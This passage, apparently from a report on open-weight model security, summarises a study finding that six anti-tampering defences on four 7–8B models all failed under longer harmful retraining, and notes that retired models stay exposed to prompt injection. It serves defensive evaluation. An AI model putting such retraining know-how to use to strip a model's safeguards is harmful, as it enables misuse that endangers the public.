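Some developers have therefore tried to build defences that survive harmful retraining. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveyed fifteen of these methods. Some are meant to prevent the model from learning harmful behaviour. Others are meant to make it lose its general ability if somebody trains it to be harmful, so that the attacker is left with a useless model. The methods' developers had typically tested them against a fixed amount of retraining, but an attacker who has the weights can keep training.

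The team applied six of the defences to four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then ran the same harmful training for longer. They tested each combination under three training settings, for a total of 72 runs. In every run, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. Some of the increases were small, but the average was 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under the most aggressive setting, the six defended versions of Llama 3.1 ended with harmfulness scores within 0.013 of an undefended version's.

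Some defences were weaker than others. One kept harmfulness low on one of the models throughout. In several other runs, the model became harmful only as it lost general ability, so the attacker gained less than the harm score suggests. But Zloczower and colleagues deliberately changed only the attack's length. A real attacker could also adapt the method to the defence, and might do better.

These defences fail for a different reason from a hosted model's safeguards. They can fail on the day of release, even if attackers have not improved, because the developer chooses the defence first and the attacker then decides how much retraining to use to break it. A developer should therefore retrain the model until the defence fails and report how much retraining that took, much as testers report the cost to jailbreak a hosted model. If little retraining is needed and the model has a dangerous ability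 that free models lack, withholding the model only works before release.

Whoever runs an open-weight model decides when to retire it. A company that uses an old one to handle its email can replace it at any time, but has no shutdown date to meet. Unless the company acts, the model will keep handling email long after prompt injections that work against it have become easy to write.
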